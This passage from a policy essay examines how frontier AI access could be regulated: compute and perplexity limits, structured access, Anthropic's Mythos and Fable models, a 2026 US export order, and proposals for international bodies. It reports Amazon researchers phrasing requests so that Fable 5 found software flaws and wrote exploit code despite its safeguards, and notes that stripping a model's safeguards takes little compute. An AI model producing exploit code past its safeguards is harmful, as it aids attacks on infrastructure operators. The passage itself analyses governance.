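Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Compute is the usual substitute, although nobody knows how much of it makes a model dangerous. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A single invention can also weaken a compute limit. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's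 language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

The conditional treaty depends on tests of the model itself, which have other problems. Rewording a prompt can change the score considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way in which a system might cause harm. UK AISI said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would therefore first identify the kind of result that would persuade policymakers to order a pause, then design tests that could produce it.

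In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed another yardstick. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text of *N* tokens and gives each one a probability *p* on the basis of those before it. Perplexity is then

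exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all tokens).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Measuring it takes little extra compute because language models already learn by predicting text, and developers can track it during training.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model better at breaking into a network without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could respect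 the limit while its models became more dangerous. This is a serious objection to using perplexity as the only measure, but not to showing safeguards before each step, which laboratories could tie to a wider set of tests.

### Does restriction move use out of sight?

Gomes's objection that restriction drives AI use out of sight also applies to capability control. People may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers beyond the regulator's reach, which would move the risk without reducing it.

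The evidence for this is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case proves that evasion happens, but not how many chips the controls kept out. A cluster for frontier work costs three to five billion dollars, so the known shipments were worth roughly 3 to 5 per cent of one. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. Those tools were publicly available, so the survey is weak evidence about a system that nobody may build. Open-weight models, another of the examples, multiplied while developers were largely free to publish them. None of this evidence compares how much use the authorities could see before and after a restriction.

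Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may offset the gain where no supervised alternative exists. This argument is stronger against banning the use of existing models than against a worldwide cap on training, because users cannot switch to models that were never trained. The draft agreement also keeps existing models legal to use.

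A government could still move its AI training to a secret site. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects as one of the main threats to their agreement. Leaders who suspected such a project might have to choose between staying in the agreement, at the risk that the project would succeed, and withdrawing to build superintelligence themselves.

### The water utility under a ceiling

For the water utility, the timing of a capability limit matters as much as its strictness. A strict limit on training imposed a few years ago would probably have prevented Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed. The utility would still have unknown flaws, but attackers would have weaker tools and need more skill to find them.

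A ceiling adopted now would come too late to prevent that. People have already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop them from using published weights. Their limit on further training would not prevent anyone from removing a model's safeguards, because that takes far less compute. Their limit on undeclared chips might hinder an attacker more. The earlier Kimi K3 takes up nearly six terabytes, while sixteen H100s have a total of 1.28 terabytes of memory. The attacker would have to compress the model heavily, run it slowly, use a smaller one or hide a larger cluster. Renting chips in a declared facility might also work, because inspectors there would be looking for banned training and not for attacks on waterworks.

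The utility would mainly gain time. If attackers' models stopped improving, its staff could use today's models to work through the flaws those models can find, as fast as work on the pumps allows. But during the halt, the utility would not get a better model, which might find the remaining flaws or devise repairs for equipment its maker no longer supports. Its government has no seat on the council, so it would have no vote on when the halt ended.

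## Access decided by a company or by one government

Regulated access already exists in two forms. Developers choose who may use their most capable models, and the United States government has begun to approve or overrule those choices. The water utility's government has no vote in either process. Developers and the United States government already have the staff and the legal power to act, so an international body would be worth creating only if it improved on them.

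### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them the model itself. AI researchers were then debating which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane thought that withholding selected details could not separate good uses from bad ones, because a user knows either too little to run the system at all or enough to run it for any purpose. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run it without finding substitute code online, but anyone who found that code could use the chatbot for any purpose.

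A hosted service avoids this problem because the customer gets the model's answers but not its weights. Laboratories that print DNA to order similarly screen each order and keep the machine. The developer needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model, for what, and with which abilities switched on. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those limits.

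A developer can control how its model is used without changing the model. For example, it can turn away customers who plan to use the model for medical diagnosis and still leave medicine in the training data. Moonshot AI's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro took some hacking skill away from both defenders and attackers, whereas a developer that vets its customers can leave that skill intact for defenders.

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no power over how others use it. A utility company that downloads a model for finding flaws still has no say in whether an attacker can download it too. Wide availability may also favour people who are already powerful, since an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

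This is a good answer to the claim that open weights spread power evenly, but it does not justify leaving the decisions to a company. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. Another suggestion is a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which ability. An international body could use structured access as well as a company can.

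### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a serious test of the technique. Anthropic named eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The announcement described the kind of organisation Anthropic wanted, but included no threshold for admission or way for excluded organisations to appeal.

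By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. The common criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

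That criterion makes sense when places are scarce, because one repair by a major supplier protects all its customers. It also excludes nearly every individual water utility. A utility would benefit only if the maker of its controllers took part, found the flaws and delivered a repair the utility could install. Anthropic had admitted about 200 participants, but it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

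In October Anthropic replaced this selection with a three-tier application procedure. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the tiers and requirements.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised trial attacks and the development of attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
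| Specialized Access | Authorised trial attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

The utility could probably get Defense Access, which is open to operators of critical infrastructure. It would have to prove its identity, describe its security work, attest to certain security measures and, by default, let Anthropic retain data on its use. To run trial attacks on its own systems, it would need Red Team Access, which is harder to get. That requires a named testing team with recognised certificates or other proof of its work, background checks and tighter control of its devices. A utility with few security staff would have to hire a testing firm, which would also need Anthropic's approval.

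An applicant that Anthropic turns down may apply again after seven days with better evidence. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The published requirements are a clear improvement on April, when outsiders could only guess why one organisation had access and another did not, but they still leave the utility with nobody outside Anthropic to appeal to.

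Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. In April, the company suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might be the best long-term home for large security projects of this kind.

### The American rule of January 2025

The US government first tried to regulate foreign access to frontier AI through a general rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most others received quotas of computing power, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls an unprecedented step.

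The department also put model weights under export control for the first time. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It did not cover open-weight models. The rule restricted where the weights could go but did not mention use through a hosted service, so the utility could have kept using an American model from abroad. The rule would have affected the utility mainly through its effect on the number of chips in its country's data centres.

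The rule put some allies in the middle tier, and they objected. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements.

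The rule had faults, but it was public, so a government could look up its tier, see what that tier entailed and lobby for a better one. The administration withdrew the rule without replacing it, but kept the broad legal powers behind it. When officials became alarmed about a single model a year later, they could therefore act at once, but they had no published criteria to apply.

### The order of 12 June 2026

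On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

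Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the order covered people inside the country, including some Anthropic employees. The stated fear, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

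Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Customers who rented the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered security specialists working for America's international partners, who had the most obvious defensive use for the models.

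The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that American security firms had kept their access to the earlier Mythos model while a European agency had lost it, and that Anthropic had not explained its criteria. Where the order left the choice open, Anthropic was deciding which defenders kept a tool of national importance.

#### Was the danger real?

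Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the order on the day it arrived. The company said the government had presented only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, and said the same standard, applied to every developer, would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law by Congress.

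Anthropic later repeated the Amazon test on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration attack. If that is right, the order took a useful model away from defenders, while attackers could still get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its comparison covers only the technique in the Amazon report. Officials may have reasoned that one weakness made others likely, and that those could give users access to Mythos-level hacking skill. That would be a reasonable argument for a short precautionary halt. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials made this argument or how strong their case was.

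#### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the second allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for applying the second power to all foreigners, whatever the country or purpose.

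A more basic difficulty was that American export law might not cover remote use of a hosted model. The law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a customer of a hosted model never sees the weights or the code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

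The department could answer that access gives away part of the technology, because rivals can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument. Engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), however, called the government's legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though the facts were murky. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, eleven days after the models became unavailable.

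### From "trusted partners" to restoration

When G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They had not settled who these partners would be. A source in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* said that they could be countries or companies. Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, expected progress within weeks. Macron also warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

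If a country is the trusted partner, its government can presumably choose which of its utilities and hospitals use the model. But it may have no say if Washington instead chooses individual companies operating there as partners, one by one.

The first exemptions came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex to a second letter. The letter's terms, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, and users abroad still did not know when they would get either model back.

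Semafor had also reported that American officials were worried about a Project Glasswing partner they considered too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is an American ally, so being from an allied country did not guarantee that American officials would trust a company.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. According to DW, the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

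People around the world could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was therefore more useful for security work, but it was still available only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic was discussing with the government when its international partners could get access to it.

### After the restoration

The government's influence over new models extends beyond Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which OpenAI called a short-term step. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. An executive order from early June set up a voluntary procedure for developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted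 partners.

Anthropic has promised American agencies early access to its most significant models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them. This gives the agencies better evidence than they had in June and more time to act on it before anyone depends on the model. But it also gives one government influence over what every other country receives and when, under criteria that remain hard to see. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not release details of its testing procedure.

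China, the other producer state, is also preparing controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

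In the American order of June, Lutnick restricted the use of a hosted service. The Chinese draft would instead leave hosted services alone and require licences to transfer the technology itself. This could be the more serious change for the utility, because Chinese open-weight models are its main fallback if the United States cuts off access. Simplified licensing may be a formality, but if it is not, the utility might have to use later models on Chinese terms.

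### What speed costs

Companies and single governments can act quickly. Anthropic shut down two models worldwide on the day it received the order, and trained and tested a new filter in about two weeks. If an attacker really had gained control of a dangerous ability, a body that needed several states to agree might not have acted in that time.

They also have expertise that a new institution would struggle to match. A developer knows its model better than any outsider does, and Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before release. The Commerce Department could draw on CAISI, whose researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

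Responsibility was less clear than might be expected when one cabinet member signed the letters and one company ran the service. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what standard the department had applied, whether rival models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who in the administration would decide on restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If members of Congress did not know, a utility abroad was unlikely to be able to find out.

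The department acted quickly partly by leaving out checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). A review of even two or three days might have included the comparison with other models that Anthropic later published. But if the model did have a dangerous ability, a review would have left it available for longer.

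Secrecy also harmed the government's position. The government did not explain why it had acted against only one developer, and some observers suspected that it was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

Those affected had very unequal means of objecting. Anthropic negotiated with officials every day. Members of Congress could demand answers, and customers could go to an American court. The other G7 leaders could raise the matter with President Trump over dinner. A utility in a country outside the G7 could do little but wait. It would usually have no claim under its contract either, because its provider had obeyed the law.

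Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. It may have reflected a legitimate security concern, or a mistaken or disproportionate response to one. American customers lost the models too, which fits this view. But an accidental cut-off still leaves the utility without its model. It may be harder to guard against than a deliberate one, because a government can try to stay on good terms with Washington but cannot prevent a weakness in an American product from alarming American officials.

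Commercial interest offers some protection, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and do not want to lose it. This interest did not prevent the shutdown in June, although it may have helped to shorten it.

### Satellites, encryption and the worth of a promise

Washington could promise its allies reliable access to advanced AI, but the history of satellite navigation suggests that many would not rely on the promise. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe then built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of these systems at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that such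 assurances are never fully credible.

"Never fully" is right, but the example does not show that the assurances were worthless. Governments may also want their own satellites for industry and prestige, and Russia and China were rivals of the United States, not allies relying on its word. Europe's decision is the strongest evidence, because Europe paid for a second system while a free one was working.

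Europe built Galileo so that it would not have to depend on GPS, but few of the states that distrust American promises could build their own frontier AI models. A navigation system remains useful for many years once it is in orbit, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Most of these states would have to make do with older or open-weight models.

The failure of American encryption controls in the 1990s also raises doubt about whether a state can control software that anyone can copy. The June order did not have this weakness, because no customer had a copy of Fable 5 to keep. A government can control a hosted model far more completely than it controlled encryption software.

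Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration attack that had helped cause the shutdown, but no letter to Anthropic could affect Kimi's use. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the knowledge of how to build frontier systems moves with the people who have it. One government can therefore withdraw a model from its allies within hours, but it can keep a comparable ability from its adversaries only until another developer catches up.

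Breaking a promise of access also harms the producer state, because allies that lose access have a reason to turn to Chinese models, over which Washington has even less influence. A promise would be easier to believe if the government that made it could not withdraw access alone. The diplomats at Evian described the trusted-partners plan as an exemption from an American ban, and a government that grants an exemption can normally withdraw it.

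## Access decided by a body of several states

Dutch members of parliament asked their government whether the loss of access to Anthropic's two models in June 2026 had resulted purely from a domestic American decision, without any European say or right of appeal. The state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), answered yes at the end of August and added that all users had lost access.

If a body answerable to several states, including the Netherlands, had controlled access, the Dutch government could have argued and voted before the models went offline, or at least soon afterwards. No such body exists for AI. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many international AI institutions, but most would set standards and leave decisions about access with whoever makes them now.

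### What the model requires

Regulated access under multinational oversight requires a body that answers to several states and has power over access. Suppliers as well as users must have duties, and approved users must actually receive access. An arrangement that lacks any of these may still be useful, but it is a different approach.

A body answers to several states if they jointly appoint its leaders, approve its rules and can overturn its decisions. Project Glasswing did not meet this test, even though it had partners in more than 15 countries, because Anthropic chose them. The voting rule also matters. If each producer state can veto any approval, one government can still deny the water utility access, although the other states would see it do so.

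A body with power over access can admit a user, attach conditions and withdraw permission. It does not need to own the model, because the provider of a hosted model can carry out the body's decisions. But the provider must also obey its own country's law. Even if an international body had approved the utility before June 2026, Anthropic would have had to cut it off when Lutnick's letter arrived. The body's approval is only a recommendation unless the producer state agrees to treat it as a valid export licence, or to override it only on grounds the members have accepted.

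The multinational body could decide access to frontier AI systems and leave the others to national law. Toh and Jain would let people use deliberately limited learning systems anonymously, require registration for stronger research systems, and reserve systems at or near the frontier for vetted organisations and purposes.

Users would have to state their purpose, secure their accounts and accept some monitoring. Developers would need obligations too, because otherwise they could refuse to serve an approved utility, charge it more than it can pay or retire the model without notice. They could also publish the model's weights, and then nobody would need approval to use it.

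Finally, an approval does little for a utility that cannot use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go well beyond access, and that overcoming them would take education, infrastructure and substantial resources. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) notes that roughly a third of humanity is still offline and that donated hardware is useless without power, connectivity and engineers.

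Well-connected users can also lose a service that runs abroad. Stauffacher describes how strikes on large Gulf data centres during the June 2026 hostilities disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states outside the conflict. A body that promised access would therefore need providers with spare capacity in more than one place. It would also have to decide quickly and approve more than a few applicants, because very few approvals or a year's wait for an answer would have much the same effect on everyone else as a ban.

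### Standards bodies, clubs of allies and joint laboratories

Most of the diplomacy of autumn 2026 points towards a standards body. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but neither producer state.

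The signatories want mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also ask United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Such an institution might have helped in June by comparing Fable 5 with rival models and giving other governments evidence to challenge the American order. But it could not have kept any accounts open, because the powers the signatories list for it do not include any over access. They do say that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI.

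In November, a smaller group of states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Oversight stays with national authorities, so the declaration would not have prevented the June order.

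OpenAI had already supported a more ambitious membership. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that the company backed a body led by the United States with China as a member. The plan's main attraction is that it would include both producer states. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policies on high-risk deployments. This coordination could affect who gets a model, but the report mentions no power to grant or refuse access.

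A club of allies can have the power over access that a standards body lacks. Whether it amounts to multinational oversight depends on who makes the decisions. Under the trusted-partners plan from Evian, the United States would have kept that role. If the members voted and the United States accepted the result, the club would meet the definition for its members. A utility in a country outside the club would gain nothing, because several foreign governments, instead of one, would control its access and its own government would still have no say.

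Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China. Belfield's reasons are the general antagonism between the United States and China, China's objections to American controls on AI chips, and Western fears of espionage. China has proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese institutions, recommends a framework centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking.

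The result could be two bodies, each approving users for its own side's models. A utility refused by one could then apply to the other, so it would depend less on either. An attacker could do the same and would need only one careless approval.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest more modest schemes, run by developers, that would preserve access for national cybersecurity agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied states, even when a government curtails general access. These could start much sooner than a new international body. They would protect the utility only if its country counted as an ally, and only while the producer state tolerated the exception.

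Joint laboratories are a third related arrangement. The usual example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states run together. Ho and colleagues propose a similar AI Safety Project, in which leading researchers would share computing power and study advanced models. The project would get the models through agreements with their developers, so it would seek access rather than grant it. Developers might hesitate to agree because participants could copy a model's weights or learn how to replicate it.

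A laboratory that builds its own frontier model has more control over who uses it. Belfield describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in secure facilities. The partners could decide who uses those models, but they would have no say over equally capable models that others build, so an attacker they refused could go to another supplier. Only a ban on rival projects, such as the one planned for the Multinational AGI Consortium, would prevent that.

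### What the proposals would offer and withhold

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them by function, with enforcing restrictions and distributing access as separate categories. Regulated access has to combine the two, since the same decision gives a useful system to one party and keeps it from another. The review notes that institutions tend to attach conditions when they share something both useful and dangerous, and gives the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a possible example.

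The plan by Ho and colleagues assigns setting standards and distributing access to separate bodies. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would obtain advanced AI and distribute it. It could buy access from developers in bulk, much as Gavi, the international vaccine partnership, negotiates contracts for vaccines, or it could fund new systems. States might have to accept the rules before joining the Collaborative, for instance by regulating AI more strictly or restricting its military use.

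Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative's technology could be used, among other things, to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure, which is what the utility wants. But they recognize that a system capable of protecting infrastructure is likely to be capable of attacking it, so the Collaborative might spread the danger it was meant to reduce. It might therefore have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. They leave open whether the Collaborative could balance access against this risk.

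The separation is useful in practice because a body under pressure to distribute AI would not judge whether its own members follow the rules. The drawback is that the Collaborative would only be a customer. It could negotiate a contract that obliges a developer to keep serving its members, but a contract does not override export law, so the Collaborative would have lost Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else.

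*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or individual models. To be certified, a state would have to regulate its AI industry according to minimum international standards. Other states would make market access depend on certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

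Each state would write these bans into its own law, and the organisation could require such a law for certification. Punishment for breaking the rules would then follow automatically unless states acted together to prevent it. Usually, states have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, so each has a reason to leave the task to others.

National regulators would deal with the companies, so states with frontier developers would not have to admit foreign inspectors. The organisation could offer monitoring as a service to states that lack a capable regulator. Producer states would probably accept this arrangement more readily than direct international control, but it would make a utility's treatment depend on its government. A careful utility would be penalised if its state failed to gain certification. An attacker might also go undetected in a certified state. Certification would not oblige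 any developer to sell. Trager and colleagues leave the sharing of safe AI to the organisation or to a separate one.

Belfield proposes four institutions and relies on chip sales to encourage compliance. The first is domestic regulation, under which governments could eventually approve large training runs and decide whether a developer may release a risky model. The second, an International AI Agency, would harmonise these national systems and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate, so it would also promote access through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. Under the third, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the agency's safeguards. The fourth is an allied partnership for building frontier models.

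Chips are easier to withhold than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. They also become outdated quickly, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long. According to Belfield, the agreement would need active participation from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Belfield concedes that states might resent it as an unfair division between those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who could object.

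Chips are a poor substitute for the model access the utility needs. Its country could run open-weight models on them, but the agreement would not give anyone an account with Anthropic. Withholding chips is also a slow and indiscriminate penalty for misuse, since it weakens a whole country over several years and does not stop an attacker who already has a hosted account.

The UN's advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Stauffacher argues that such countries will not accept limits on dangerous AI if the limits seem designed to keep them behind. Stauffacher therefore proposes that the binding rules cover only extreme risks and come with a commitment to share technology. The model is bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed common rules for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial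 system and left other banking rules to each state.

The binding rules would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that also show capability well beyond the previous state of the art. They would address loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold regularly. In return, countries would get regional computing centres, openly published models financed as public goods, such as Switzerland's Apertus, and help adapting open models. Stauffacher warns that this commitment must be funded and come early, because many poorer countries feel that the nuclear bargain delivered less than it promised.

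The plan's weakness is that it restricts one group of systems and promises access to another. The utility would get help with an open model, but the frontier model that finds the most flaws would be subject to the binding rules, and the plan has no procedure for giving users access to it. The rules could also conflict with the promise of access. If an open model crossed the threshold, the rules might forbid its release just when it became useful enough to fulfill that promise.

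Gomes combines some of these ideas. A multilateral body would use checks built into AI chips to certify compliance with safety standards, and would audit participants when somebody disputed the result. It would refer serious or repeated violations to an enforcement body. States could then impose export controls on the offender and exclude it from shared pools of computing power.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who receives access, and to what | What they owe | What follows a breach |
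|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | One body makes the rules and another distributes AI | Members and underserved groups, to advanced AI | Possibly stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Possible loss of AI or computing, or import bans |
| Trager and colleagues | An organisation certifies states, whose regulators supervise companies | Certified states, to AI markets and possibly chips | National rules that meet minimum standards | Loss of certification and market access |
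| Belfield | An agency monitors compliance and states control chip exports | Compliant states, to advanced chips and help in using AI | Safeguards, monitoring and tracking of chips | No more advanced chips until the state complies |
| Stauffacher | States negotiate through the UN and a scientific panel reviews the threshold | Countries short of AI resources, to open models and pooled computing | Limits on extreme risks | No specific penalty |
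| Gomes | A multilateral body certifies and audits | Participants, to shared computing | Compliance with safety standards | Export controls and loss of shared computing |
| Body supported by OpenAI | A US-led group that includes China | Nobody | Common benchmarks and shared information | No reported penalty |
| Call of September 2026 | UN members would design the institution | Nobody | Common standards and verification | No specific penalty |

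Only the Collaborative would decide who may use advanced AI systems, and only for systems it had bought or built. Trager and colleagues and Belfield propose controlling markets or chips, and Gomes proposes controlling computing power. These controls would give an international body indirect influence over access. Stauffacher proposes expanding access to open models without regulating individual users. The body that OpenAI supports and the one in the September call would set standards. The Paris declaration would leave even the enforcement of standards to national authorities.

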